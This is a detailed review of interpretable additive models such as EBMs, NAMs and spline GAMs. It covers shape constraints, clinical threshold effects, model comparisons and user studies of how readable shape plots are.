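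Smoothing can leave a model's accuracy almost unchanged. In *Genetic Generalized Additive Models*, Shankar and Cohen (2026) used a search procedure to choose which features of Californian districts to include in a house-price model, which to model with splines, and how strongly to smooth each spline. Over five runs, the models chosen as a compromise between error and complexity had an average error of 0.683, against 0.673 for a standard spline model, and a complexity score of 0.11, against 0.44. That score measures the width of the uncertainty bands and the share of features used, so it reflects smoothness only indirectly.

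Dimitriadis and colleagues expected smooth models to perform better on unfamiliar cases. In each of 40 regression datasets, they held a connected region of the data out of training and then tested on it. Their spline model lost less accuracy than LightGBM (p = 0.006). But they set the weight of the roughness penalty to zero, so the penalty can't explain the result. The advantage may come from the splines themselves or from the limit of two features per term, which LightGBM did not have.

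### Jumps at round numbers

Some real curves have jumps because people follow rules. Suppose the risk of death rises steadily with a blood measurement, and doctors are supposed to start an effective treatment at 3.5. The observed risk drops suddenly at 3.5 if they follow the rule strictly, but bends down over a wider range if they follow it loosely.

In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) used EBMs to look for such patterns. Their data came from records of pneumonia patients at 78 US hospitals and from three intensive-care datasets collected at one hospital over about three decades. In the pneumonia data, risk jumped when systolic blood pressure fell below 80.

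The newest intensive-care dataset covers 76,540 hospital stays. High creatinine is a sign of poor kidney function, but risk was highest at moderately raised levels of 3 to 5 mg/dL and fell at higher levels. Continuous kidney replacement therapy became sharply more common at 3 mg/dL and again at 6. For sodium, risk fell above 150 mEq/L, where patients got more water and electrolytes. Patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145, though their condition was more severe.

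Lengerich and colleagues test for a jump by replacing the step with a short sloping line and checking how much worse the model then fits the outcomes. They also look for peaks, where risk rises and then falls. They ignore valleys, because these usually mark a healthy range.

A smooth curve would spread a drop at 3.5 over the neighbouring values and hide where the rule applies. A constraint that the curve never fall would turn the drop into a plateau. If the four steps in the isotonic example were creatinine levels, with treatment starting at the third, the repaired curve would not show the treatment's effect.

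These findings are observational, and Lengerich and colleagues accept that some apparent jumps may come from thin data. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) proposes checking a jump by calculating the share of near-best models that have it. A jump that appears in nearly all of them is hard to dismiss as an accident of fitting.

### When a constraint hides a problem

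The main objection to constraints is that they guarantee a plausible plot even when the data are flawed. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019) gives an example from intensive care. Some patients had no recorded oxygen ratio, and the gaps were not random, presumably because doctors order the test for patients they are worried about. Filling the gaps with the average value can make a model predict the wrong risk for everyone near that average. On an unconstrained plot, this could appear as an odd dip in the middle of the curve. A monotone curve cannot show such a dip, so the modeller might miss the problem. The remedy is to give missing values their own score, which a constraint on the curve's direction does not do.

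Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez make a more general version of this argument. They want interpretable models to reveal biases in the data, and a model that already favours certain patterns may be unable to show others. They still recommend monotonicity, but only after layers that are free to learn any features.

Defenders of constraints reply that most reversals are noise. *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* (2023) points to two common causes: there are often few cases at the extremes of a feature, and many effects level off. Small errors can reverse a curve that is almost flat. If the true rise between two steps is 0.01, and there are so few cases that each estimate is typically off by 0.05, the steps will come out in the wrong order about 44 per cent of the time.

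Chen and Ye trained an unconstrained NAM on data from 299 patients with heart failure, and it made high blood pressure and diabetes look good for survival. Constraints removed both effects, and the AUC rose from 89.8 to 90.6 per cent. Noise is a reasonable explanation for the reversed effects, but closer medical attention to diabetics could also produce the one for diabetes, and 299 patients are too few to tell.

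Experts can also be wrong about the direction, because a curve shows the effect of a feature with the others held fixed. *Constrained Generalized Additive 2 Model with Consideration of High-Order Interactions* (2021) uses a constraint to stop predicted house prices from falling as the number of rooms rises, and attributes such falls to noise or a lack of data. But if the model includes floor area, a lower price may be correct, because more rooms for a given floor area means smaller rooms.

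The reply is convincing where a reversal rests on few cases and disappears when the modeller refits the curve on other samples. The objection is stronger where a reversal rests on many cases and recurs, as the sodium effect did in all three intensive-care datasets. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* offers a more formal test, searching the near-best models for one that is monotone. If there is one, the constraint reduces accuracy only a little; if not, the data conflict with the constraint and someone should find out why. On small datasets, however, accuracy is a poor way to detect a wrong constraint. Even Koklev's reversed constraints caused no statistically detectable loss of accuracy on the German credit data.

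When a reversal persists and its cause is known, the right curve depends on how the model will be used. A hospital that wants to forecast deaths under current care should keep the drop in risk at high creatinine. If it wants to decide who needs treatment, the drop is dangerous, because the model would rate the sickest patients as safe because of the treatment they usually get. Isotonic repair doesn't solve this, since the pooled value of 0.3 lies between the 0.4 of untreated patients just below the threshold and the 0.2 of treated patients above it, and so describes neither group. Without treatment, the second group's risk would probably be above 0.4.

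Modellers can avoid much of the conflict by plotting the unconstrained curve first. Koklev recommends comparing it with the constrained curve as a routine part of validation. *A Machine-Learned Comorbidity Index* (2026) does something similar for a score of how ill hospital patients are. It plots both the raw risk in 60 groups of patients and an isotonic curve, so readers can see which dips the constraint removed.

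## Comparing additive models by looking at their plots

Researchers also compare types of additive model by fitting several to the same data and judging which plots they can read. The fullest early example is by Zschech and colleagues. They wanted a neutral comparison, because most earlier comparisons came from the developers of one of the competing methods.

They trained five additive models: splines, an EBM, a NAM, GAMI-Net and an ExNN, the network whose curves are functions of weighted sums of features. They also trained linear or logistic regression, a decision tree and four black boxes. Seven of the twelve datasets had a yes-or-no outcome and five had a numeric one. The smallest covered 205 cars and the largest 103,904 airline passengers, and the number of features ranged from 8 to 99. The researchers left the additive models at their default or recommended settings, except that they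 gave the EBM ten interactions.

A black box scored best on eight datasets and an additive-type model on five, counting one tie. Zschech and colleagues call the gaps marginal and conclude that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. That is fair for the yes-or-no tasks, where the best additive-type model never trailed by more than 0.012 in F1 score (1 is perfect). But on bicycle rentals, the EBM's error of 0.060 was almost 50% higher than XGBoost's 0.041.

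The NAM did badly, with an error above 1 on all five regression datasets. The researchers appear to have standardised the quantities to be predicted, in which case a model that always predicted the average would have scored about 1. GAMI-Net scored 1.00 on the two smallest datasets, so it may have learned nothing from them.

### What the census plots looked like

To judge readability, they turned to one dataset, Adult, which covers about 30,000 people from the 1994 US census. The task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. These were the scores and training times:

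| Model | F1 score | Seconds per training run |
|---|---|---|
| Splines | 0.854 | 39 |
| EBM | 0.866 | 22 |
| GAMI-Net | 0.856 | 520 |
| ExNN | 0.851 | 44 |
| NAM | 0.727 | 1,568 |
| Logistic regression | 0.846 | 0.1 |
| XGBoost | 0.868 | 0.5 |

The researchers used two of Lipton's criteria. They assessed simulatability by looking at each model's entire output, and decomposability by looking at single curves, mainly those for age, capital gain and weekly working hours.

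The spline curve for age was smooth. It turned positive at about 30, rose until about 50, dipped slightly until 70 and then rose again until 80. GAMI-Net's curve looked similar. The EBM's curve followed roughly the same course in steps, with extra narrow peaks at particular ages. Zschech and colleagues considered all three easy to understand.

The three models differed more on capital gain, where their curves had different shapes even though their F1 scores were within 0.012 of each other. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that additive models with similar accuracy often look quite different. The three models also ranked the features differently. The EBM gave several features almost equal importance, while GAMI-Net relied mostly on one. The researchers suspect that this feature absorbed part of the effect of others, much as the district absorbed group membership in the bank's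 loss model.

The remaining two models failed the inspection. The NAM had overfitted, which made its curves extremely jagged, and the researchers could not fix this without intensive tuning. The ExNN's curves were smooth, but the horizontal axis of each one was a mixture of features. Suppose the bank's loan model had a curve over 0.5 × income + 0.3 × debt ratio − 0.2 × age. The loan officer could not look up a debt ratio on that axis. The debt ratio might also be part of the mixtures for the other curves, so she would have to trace it through all of them to find its effect.

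### Four design principles

From the scores and plots, Zschech and colleagues derive four principles for people who develop such models:

1. **Constrain the curves so that they can capture complex patterns but stay comprehensible.** Splines may smooth over a real threshold, while an EBM or NAM may show jumps that nobody can justify. They suggest that a future model could let the user choose between smooth and jagged curves.
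2. **Keep the model's complexity manageable.** This counts against the ExNN's mixtures, and against the EBM because it had no way to drop features.
3. **Let people control the structure.** An expert may want a sparse model when many features are correlated and irrelevant, but a dense one when looking for bias in the data.
4. **Make the model easy to use with little training effort.** People who inspect plots often adjust the model and train it again, which is tedious if each round takes half an hour.

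A table in the study compares the models on these points:

| Model | Curves | Compactness | What the modeller can control | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splines | smooth | low complexity | sparsity, smoothness | simple set-up, medium time |
| EBM | steps with sharp jumps | increased complexity, no sparsity | number of interactions | simple set-up, fast |
| NAM | jagged | low complexity | regularisation to limit jaggedness | extensive tuning, slow |
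| GAMI-Net | smooth | low complexity | sparsity, smoothness, interactions | moderate tuning and time |
| ExNN | smooth, over mixtures | high complexity | sparsity, smoothness | moderate tuning and time |

The entries for compactness are hard to reconcile. The EBM gets a worse rating than the NAM because it lacks sparsity, but the table lists no sparsity control for the NAM either, and a standard NAM also has a curve for every feature. The real reason may be that the EBM also had up to ten heat maps. A model can evidently also count as low in complexity when its curves are too jagged to read.

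### A larger benchmark with tuning

The same group later repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven additive models with seven common ones on twenty datasets. This time the group searched extensively for good settings, using 68,500 training runs, or about 245 for each combination of model and dataset. They again found no strict trade-off on tabular data, and again examined the plots qualitatively.

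According to Dimitriadis and colleagues, the additive models were more interpretable than the black boxes on six measures: additivity, sparsity, linearity, smoothness, monotonicity and visualizability. All six names also appear in Sudjianto and Zhang's star template. An additive model meets the additivity and visualizability criteria by construction, so it has an advantage over any black box even before its curves are examined.

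Tuning answers the main objection to the earlier accuracy figures, especially the NAM's, but it may not be able to answer the objection to the NAM's plots. A search normally picks the settings with the lowest error on held-out data, and those settings may not produce the most readable curve. On Agarwal and colleagues' intensive-care data, two kinds of NAM unit gave visibly different curves with the same accuracy. A search could have picked either, and someone would still have had to look at the curve to decide whether it was readable.

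### Judging without a standard

In the 2022 study, the authors made that decision themselves. They knew which model had produced each plot and were experts in additive models, so what they found easy may not be easy for a loan officer. They acknowledge this limitation, call their inspection a first step, and plan experiments with data scientists and decision-makers.

They also gave no criterion for telling a readable curve from an unreadable one. They judged the EBM's age curve readable despite its extra peaks, and the NAM's curves, which had many more, unreadable. Few people would dispute either judgment, but they could disagree about a curve somewhere between the two. A count of the turns in each curve, or ratings from several people who didn't know which model they were looking at, would have given other researchers something to check.

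The choice of dataset matters too. Adult has 15 features with familiar meanings, but the crime dataset in the same study has 99, and a spline model of it could need 99 curves, even if each one is perfectly smooth. Even for Adult, the published figure shows at most the ten most important features of each model. Nobody worked out a prediction from the plots, so the study provides much better evidence about decomposability than about simulatability.

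Using default settings weakens the comparison further, since *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* notes that a model's settings, as well as its type, affect how its plots look. The researchers saw only one NAM with one set of defaults. Their conclusion about the ExNN is more secure because it mixes features by design, although a sparser version would mix fewer.

Still, inspecting plots takes little effort and does catch gross failures. The NAM's jagged curves and poor scores both pointed to overfitting. Researchers can reasonably reject a plot that looks like random noise without first running a user study.

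Informal inspection is still common. Dimitriadis and colleagues, for example, present plots of their spline-based GA2M for four datasets, on aircraft noise, concrete strength, stock prices and football players. They report that the curves and heat maps all show trends that "make sense" for the features, but they don't describe what kind of trend would not. Their model includes a heat map for every pair of features, so the same check on the bank's fifty features would involve 1,225 maps.

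Each curve is plotted over a histogram of the data, and each map has dots where the data lie, so readers can see that large regions are empty. Dimitriadis and colleagues acknowledge that the plots still have steep slopes and bends in some of these regions, for example in the curve for superplasticizer, an additive in concrete, and in the map of a footballer's height against his release clause. They leave open whether such structure is a failure or a reasonable extrapolation.

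Their own experiment with regions held out of training suggests caution. In those regions, R² (the share of variation that the model explains) fell by 0.16 for stocks, 0.19 for concrete, 0.20 for aircraft noise and 0.32 for footballers, where it had started at only 0.65. If a trend makes sense where there are no data, that mostly shows that the model matches the reader's expectations.

### One hill or valley per map

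Some researchers have responded by changing what the model can draw. Koike, who considers the heat maps of EBMs too irregular to interpret, proposes the *bivariate additive model* (BAM). It is a GA2M without separate single-feature curves. Its prediction is an intercept plus a number of components, each of which depends on two features and forms a single hill or valley:

f = a · exp(−½ (h1²/λ1 + h2²/λ2))

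Here a is the height of the hill, or the depth of the valley if a is negative. The distances h1 and h2 run from the centre along two perpendicular axes, which may be tilted, and √λ1 and √λ2 are the widths along those axes. Each width can differ between the two sides of the centre, so the hill can be steep on one side and gentle on the other. The shape has eight parameters: one height, two coordinates for the centre, one angle and four widths.

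Suppose the bank's BAM has a hill of height 1.2 centred on low income and high debt ratio. An applicant at the centre gets +1.2, one who is one width away along each axis gets 1.2 × e^(−1) = 0.44, and one who is three widths away along each axis gets almost nothing. The officer can describe the whole component by saying that risk is highest for people with low incomes and high debt ratios and falls with distance from that point.

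During training, each component starts with a mixture of all the features and gradually narrows to two. If both are the same feature, the component becomes an ordinary curve with one hump. The result depends heavily on the starting point, so Koike trains each model ten times and keeps the version with the lowest training error.

His illustration is a model of who survived the sinking of the Titanic, with three components. One is a hill centred on women in first class, and another is a valley centred on older passengers in third class. The last adds a little for women travelling without a sibling or spouse. For one passenger the sum is

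−0.010 + 0.005 − 2.012 + 0.097 = −1.92

which gives a survival probability of 0.128. The passenger died. Koike compares the first two components with what historians know about the evacuation and finds them consistent. This is still inspection by the author, though with outside knowledge to check against.

The accuracy figures come from larger models, with 15 components. The first three columns of this table show errors (lower is better), and the last three show AUC (higher is better).

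| Model | Californian houses | Bicycle rentals | Wine quality | Titanic | Adult | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.728 | 141.9 | 0.755 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.825 |
| EBM without interactions | 0.550 | 99.8 | 0.698 | 0.857 | 0.928 | 0.829 |
| BAM, 15 components | 0.589 | 66.0 | 0.721 | 0.869 | 0.912 | 0.824 |
| EBM with interactions | 0.462 | 49.4 | 0.667 | 0.865 | 0.929 | 0.831 |

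Koike describes the BAM as comparable to standard additive models and close to GA2Ms on some datasets. On bicycle rentals, where interactions matter a lot, it is clearly better than an additive model without interactions. The Titanic scores vary too much between test samples to show which model is better. On the other four datasets the BAM is somewhat worse than the plain EBM, and on diabetes it is no better than logistic regression. Compared with the EBM with interactions, the BAM's error is 27 per cent higher on houses and 34 per cent higher on bicycles.

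In return, the BAM has only 15 maps to inspect. With its default settings, the EBM may use five times as many interactions as features, so the bicycle model, with 13 features, could have 65 heat maps and 13 curves. Koike finds that adding components generally improves accuracy, so a modeller can choose how many plots to inspect in exchange for better accuracy.

A sum of simple components can still be complicated. Bicycle rentals have two rush-hour peaks, and a single hill can't represent both. With 15 overlapping hills and valleys, the effect of one feature may be spread over several maps that the reader has to add up. This already happens in the Titanic model, where sex appears in two of the three components. Koike did not test whether people read hills more accurately than irregular maps. It seems likely that they do when reading one map at a time, but less likely when reading the whole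 model.

### Several curves for one feature

The other response is to avoid heat maps. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces the *conditionally additive local model* (CALM), which can give a feature several curves and choose between them using simple conditions on other features. In the paper's bicycle rental model, hour of day has one curve for working days and one for days off. At 8 a.m., it contributes +246 rentals on a working day and −122 on a day off. An ordinary additive model would average the two curves, and a GA2M would show the difference in a heat map.

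Training takes four steps:

1. Fit a black box, by default XGBoost, to find out where features interact.
2. For each feature, trace how the black box's prediction changes as that feature varies, once for every case in the data. If the traces differ a lot, look for conditions that sort the cases into groups with similar traces. By default this happens only for the half of the features whose traces differ most, with at most two conditions in a row and so at most four curves per feature.
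3. Keep only the splits that noticeably improve an additive approximation of the black box. If hour and temperature interact, splitting one of them is usually enough.
4. Discard the black box and fit all the curves to the data together.

A prediction is still a sum with one number per feature, so the officer can explain an applicant's score just as before. Explaining a change in the score takes more care. Suppose the bank's model has one debt curve for incomes below $40,000 and another for higher incomes, and an applicant's debt contributes +0.9 on the first and +0.3 on the second. A pay rise takes her from $38,000 to $42,000. The income curve falls by only 0.1 over that range, but moving to the other debt curve subtracts another 0.6, so the sum falls by 0.7. The income plot would mark this hidden jump with a dotted line at $40,000 and an arrow showing its direction. The size of the jump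 depends on the applicant's debt, so the plot can only give a range. In the bicycle model, the jump between 6 and 7 in the morning ranges from 36 to 334 rentals.

If a change doesn't cross a dotted line, the answer is exact. Changing the time from 8 to 10 in the morning on a working day lowers the CALM's prediction by 353 rentals in every case. The same change lowers the GA2M's prediction by 257 to 430 rentals for the middle 90 per cent of cases, depending on the other features.

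The researchers tested CALMs on 24 datasets and counted a difference only if it exceeded the variation between test samples. The CALM beat an EBM without interactions on 11 datasets and tied on 13. It beat an EBM with interactions on one, tied on 12 and lost on 11. It typically closed about a third of the gap between the EBM without interactions and XGBoost. A NAM, also without tuning for each dataset, tied with the CALM on nine of the 24, so the NAM's collapse in the 2022 comparison was probably due more to its settings than to its design.

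The CALMs had about eight more curves than a plain additive model, while the EBMs with interactions had about 15 heat maps. This advantage shrinks if the modeller wants more accuracy. On regression tasks, allowing three conditions in a row instead of two raised the share of the gap closed from 37 to 49 per cent, but roughly doubled the number of interactions in the curves. A feature that depends on many others can have a crowded plot with several dotted lines.

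The conditions could also be arbitrary. When the researchers refitted each model on five overlapping samples, 71 per cent of the features had the same conditions every time. But this figure probably overstates how stable the conditions are, because features that were never split count as agreement, and the procedure considers only about half of the features for splitting.

Unlike Koike or Zschech and colleagues, the developers of CALM tested their plots on other people. In an online study, 25 participants answered questions about how a bicycle model's prediction changes with the hour, once using a CALM's curves and once using a GA2M's curve and heat maps. They answered 54 per cent of the questions correctly with the CALM and 34 per cent with the GA2M (p < 0.05). Among the 13 who rated themselves advanced or expert in machine learning, the figures were 65 and 31 per cent, so unfamiliarity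 with heat maps doesn't seem to explain the difference.

The researchers did not balance the order of the two formats or the datasets used with them, so practice or an easier dataset could explain part of the gap. The questions also concerned a single feature, which suits a model that puts each feature's effect in one plot. Even with the CALM's curves, the participants got nearly half the answers wrong.

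## How hard shape plots are to read

Zschech and colleagues compared additive models and judged the EBM's curves readable and the NAM's unreadable, but they had no criterion for separating the two. Some of the same researchers later looked for a measure in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*. They asked people how much mental effort various plots took to read and checked which properties of a curve predicted the answers.

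### Counting kinks

The researchers fitted three types of additive model to 20 real datasets, producing 1,120 plots. They picked 144 that ranged from very simple to very complicated, standardised the axes and removed anything that showed what the curve represented. They recruited 83 people online and kept the 57 who answered all five questions of a line-graph test correctly.

After practising on some curves, each participant ranked 16 plots by effort, picked the harder of two plots eight times, and rated 32 plots from 1 (very, very low mental effort) to 9 (very, very high). At least 12 people rated each plot, and the researchers averaged their ratings. They then tried to predict the averages from five measures:

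- **Graph length:** the distance along the curve from one end to the other.
- **Polynomial degree:** the lowest degree of polynomial that closely matches the curve. A straight line has degree 1 and a simple U has degree 2.
- **Visual chunks:** the number of sections between changes of direction.
- **Kinks:** the number of local maxima and minima.
- **Kink distance:** the average distance between kinks, inverted so that a higher value means a more crowded curve.

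The table's first two columns give the share of the variation in average ratings that each measure explains, before and after a logarithmic transformation. The third gives the measure's average correlation with participants' rankings, and the last two show how often it agreed and disagreed with their paired choices.

| Measure | Fit | Fit with logarithm | Correlation with rankings | Choices matched | Choices contradicted |
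|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph length | 61.2% | 69.4% | 0.688 | 78.3% | 21.7% |
| Polynomial degree | 57.5% | 73.5% | 0.717 | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| Visual chunks | 69.1% | 85.7% | 0.677 | 70.6% | 23.7% |
| Kinks | 73.2% | 86.4% | 0.755 | 75.4% | 15.6% |
| Kink distance | 48.4% | 69.5% | 0.608 | 71.3% | 19.1% |
| Average human rating | – | – | 0.760 | 80.3% | 17.5% |

The number of kinks was the best measure overall, and predicted the rankings almost as well as the average human rating did. Graph length matched more of the paired choices, but only because no two curves had exactly the same length, while 9 per cent of the pairs had equal numbers of kinks. When the numbers differed, they predicted the choice correctly 83 per cent of the time.

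By these definitions, a curve should always have one more chunk than it has kinks, so the two counts should fit equally well before the transformation. The gap between them probably arises because the researchers' program treats small reversals differently in the two counts.

Their formula for the predicted effort, or *cognitive load*, is

load = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + kinks)

They apply it to three models' curves for the same feature:

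- 4 kinks: 1.724 + 1.377 × ln 5 = 3.94
- 6 kinks: 1.724 + 1.377 × ln 7 = 4.40
- 50 kinks: 1.724 + 1.377 × ln 51 = 7.14

They suggest choosing between the first two models based on accuracy, since their plots take similar effort to read, and warn that the third may be too complex to work with.

The formula uses a logarithm because effort rises quickly with the first few kinks and then levels off. A straight line underestimated the effort for plots in the middle of the range. A second kink adds 0.56 to the load, but a twelfth adds only 0.11. Smoothing five kinks out of a curve that has six therefore lowers the load from 4.40 to 2.68. Smoothing five out of fifty only lowers it from 7.14 to 7.00, so a jagged EBM curve has to lose most of its kinks before readers notice much difference.

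The formula also gives different scores to a curve that turns once (2.68) and one that turns forty times (6.84). Both add one to Schneider and colleagues' count of non-monotone features.

### What the formula leaves out

The 86.4 per cent applies to ratings averaged over a dozen or more people, and any one reader's effort is harder to predict. Someone can also misread a plot without feeling any strain. But the researchers report a preliminary analysis in which more participants misread values from the plots with higher predicted loads, which suggests that effort and misreading are related.

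The load score leaves out the reader's familiarity with the subject, which may matter more. A curve of bicycle rentals by hour, with two rush-hour peaks and a dip between them, has at least three kinks and a load of 3.63, but commuters will recognise it at once. A curve with one bend over an unfamiliar blood measurement has a lower load but may take longer to understand. The count also leaves out the height of each kink, so a slight wobble adds as much as a tall peak.

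Nearly a third of the recruits failed the graph test, so the general public would probably find the plots harder to read than the ratings suggest. The formula also applies to only one curve at a time, so the bank can't use it to estimate how much effort fifty plots take together. It doesn't cover bar charts or heat maps.

There is little evidence on how hard heat maps are to read. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* reports a small user study in which people answered more accurately from plots with several curves per feature than from a GA2M's heat maps. Each map is hard to read, and the reader also has to combine several plots to understand one feature. In the paper's main bicycle example, the GA2M spreads the effect of the hour over one curve and seven maps.

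### Trading accuracy for simpler displays

Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, had earlier tried to build reading effort into the choice of model. They measure it in visual chunks, so a curve with three turning points counts as four. Their method simplifies an additive model by turning some curves into straight lines, which it draws as bars in a single chart, and by dropping other features entirely. The search has four steps:

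1. Rank the features by how much information each gives about the outcome, and drop the least informative ones.
2. Among the rest, make the features with the most nearly linear relationship to the outcome into straight lines.
3. Fit splines to the others, and smooth them more strongly as the model shrinks. Otherwise the remaining curves become wigglier to make up for what the model has lost.
4. Repeat this for many combinations, and record the accuracy and the number of chunks for each.

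The modeller then picks a compromise between accuracy and simplicity. On two of four datasets, some of the resulting models were as accurate as the full additive model and as simple as a sparse linear one. On the third, the simpler models were less accurate. On the fourth, house prices in Ames, Iowa, the sparse linear model was already slightly more accurate than the full additive one.

Abdul and colleagues timed 305 people as each memorised one of 27 displays, to measure how much each element of a display slowed them. A typical curved plot added about twice as much to the logarithm of reading time as a straight-line plot, and nearly three times as much as a bar. But the number of plots seems to have mattered more than their shape. For a given number of curved plots, displays with more chunks took slightly less time. Nearly all the curves had a similar number of chunks, about 3.4 on average,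 so the experiment could hardly separate the effect of chunks from the effect of the number of plots.

The main study compared three models of Boston house prices: a sparse linear model drawn as bars, the full additive model, and a COGAM model chosen to be about as simple as the first and as accurate as the second. Only 398 of 1,858 applicants passed the graph-reading test. The groups had 130, 120 and 131 people, so 17 of those who passed are unaccounted for. Each participant studied one display, redrew parts of it from memory, and then saw it again while working out how much the price would change if a feature changed.

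Participants took longest to study the full additive model (p = 0.0043) and redrew it least accurately (p < 0.0001). But when they could see the display, those with the full model gave the best answers about price changes, followed by those with the COGAM model and then those with only bars (p < 0.0001). Some participants complained that the bars left them to do most of the arithmetic.

The simpler display was easier to remember, but the more complicated one was more useful for answering questions. A loan officer normally has the plots open while she works, so the second result probably matters more to her.

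This study also gives a reason to be careful with reported effort, because it did not differ significantly between the groups even though reading times did. Abdul and colleagues suggest that this was because everyone found the task demanding, and because people who had seen only one display had nothing to compare it with. Participants in the kink study rated dozens of plots, which avoids the second problem.

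### Finding patterns and calculating changes

Different displays suit different questions. In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018), 50 people with some technical training answered questions about a neural network that predicts bicycle rentals. Each person saw one simpler model that imitated the network. Because this is post-hoc explanation, the curves only approximated the network, but people read them the same way they read an EBM's curves. The table leaves out a sixth group, which saw a set of overlapping rules and did badly on most tasks.

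| Task | Five curves | Tree of depth 4 | Two curves | Tree of depth 2 | Linear model, two features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked the top two features correctly | 75% | 58% | 100% | 86% | 83% |
| Described the daily peaks in demand | 75% | 0% | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| Calculated the effect of a change | 33% | 25% | 14% | 100% | 83% |
| Found an error in the data | 33% | 8% | – | – | – |
| Average time in minutes | 11.7 | 17.5 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 5.2 |

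The curves were clearly best for finding patterns. People with the deeper tree mostly described demand as rising during the day and falling at night, and missed the two rush hours.

The results for calculation are more worrying. Tan and colleagues asked how predicted demand changes at 11 o'clock if the temperature rises from 15 to 20 degrees. In an additive model without interactions, the answer takes only two readings from one curve and a subtraction, the same steps the loan officer used to see the effect of paying off debt. Two thirds of the people with five curves got it wrong, as did all but one of those with two curves.

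This may be because the question required an exact figure, which is printed in a tree or an equation but has to be estimated from a curve. If so, the problem is easy to fix, since software can print the value at any point on a curve. Abdul and colleagues scored answers by how close they came and compared curves with a chart of many bars, which could explain why curves did better in their study. The groups were also very small, with about 12 people each for the first two displays, 7 for the next two and 6 for the linear model.

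### What data scientists noticed

Someone checking a model also has to notice problems that nobody has asked about. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested whether working data scientists do. Several of the researchers had helped build InterpretML, one of the two tools studied, so their critical findings about it are fairly credible.

The researchers first observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company, who explored a model of census data with a written tutorial available. Six had an EBM and its plots, and five had SHAP plots of a black-box model. The researchers had put several faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10 per cent of the high earners to 38, the average age, to imitate a careless way of filling in missing values. This produced a spike at 38 in the predictions.

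Only 4 of the 11 participants showed any suspicion about it. One EBM user saw the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Three people noticed that education appeared twice in different forms, and one noticed that a single type of employer had three names. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six issues in the exercise, but they rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

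The EBM user who accepted the lone spike had read the plot correctly but didn't treat the spike as a reason to doubt the data. Removing kinks wouldn't have helped, because a lone spike is easy to see and adds little to the predicted load.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Those with an EBM answered questions about the plots more accurately than those with SHAP, felt more confident and reported less mental effort. But few people in either group knew what the plots measured. When participants described the score axis of a single-feature plot, 1.9 per cent were accurate and 7.5 per cent were partly right. Another 43 per cent repeated the label, and 47.6 per cent did not understand the axis at all. Many confused the score with the model's prediction or the person's actual income group. A loan officer who made that mistake would read a contribution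 of +0.9 for debt ratio as the model's prediction for the applicant, when it is one term in the sum behind that prediction.

The researchers showed some participants overall feature rankings and explanations of single cases with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features seemed to matter most. These participants had less confidence in the model but did not rate it as significantly less ready for deployment. Across the whole survey, only 18.3 per cent gave the model a low rating for readiness. More experienced participants and those who read the plots more accurately tended to be more cautious, although the researchers had not planned that analysis.

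### Whether easier plots lead to better decisions

In the survey, EBM plots were easier to read than SHAP plots, but the two groups were about equally willing to deploy the model. This is some evidence that making plots easier to read doesn't automatically affect people's willingness to deploy a model.

*Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) varied the plots of a single kind of model. The researchers trained 92 EBMs on bicycle rentals, all with similar accuracy. The models differed in which features they left out, whether they had one, two or three heat maps, how finely they divided each feature, and whether the curves for temperature and wind speed had to be monotone. The 108 participants, all with management experience, rated how helpful several models were. About half then received a model that an algorithm had matched to their ratings, and the others received a random one. Everyone wrote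 five insights for the managers of a fictional bicycle company.

The matching made no significant difference. Insights scored 1.82 out of 6 with a matched model and 1.88 with a random one (p = 0.659), and people reported similar ease of use and mental effort. Most insights only described the plots.

The researchers conclude that people have distinct needs because the algorithm settled on 44 different models for 53 people. That count alone is very weak evidence, since 53 people each drawing one of 92 models at random would be expected to end up with about 40 different ones. The ratings are better evidence, because individuals often liked or disliked a setting consistently. Almost everyone disliked models in which only the wind-speed curve had to be monotone, which is a problem for any score that always counts monotonicity in a model's favour.

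Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, tested people on a task closer to a decision. They trained an EBM on too little data, which gave it implausible patterns such as higher demand for bicycles in strong wind. With the help of the model's predictions and plots, 42 people with relevant work experience predicted demand. The participants practised on 16 cases, half of which the model got badly wrong, and learned the true answer after each. They then made predictions for new cases without feedback.

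The participants predicted more accurately than the model, with an average error of 99.3 rentals against 120.6 (p < 0.001). But they correctly answered only about 48 per cent of the questions about how the model worked, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. When asked where the model was most wrong, they chose the right range about 33 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. Half of them could question a chatbot about the plots during practice, and the rest were given written answers to common questions. The chatbot made no significant difference to any of the three results.

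Kruschel and colleagues had no group that worked without plots, so the improvement may have come from the feedback or from common sense about cycling in the wind. They also didn't vary how hard the plots were to read. None of these experiments shows that easier plots lead to better decisions, and none compared the decisions people made with smooth and jagged curves on the same task. Kruschel and colleagues plan a larger study that will vary the plots, the feedback and the type of help separately and include a group with a black box.

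## Different curves with the same predictions

The loan officer can read a curve correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, because a model with a very different curve might make the same predictions. This problem is called *non-identifiability*, which means that the predictions, or the data, do not determine which shape functions are right.

How much this matters depends on whether a claim is about the model or the world. "In this model, the applicant's debt ratio adds 0.9 to the log-odds of default" is about the model, while "Debt makes people more likely to default" is about the world. If one prediction function has several possible sets of curves, even the claim about the model needs care, because the 0.9 may be different in another set. If several different functions fit the data about equally well, the claim about the world is in doubt, even if each plot describes its own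 model exactly.

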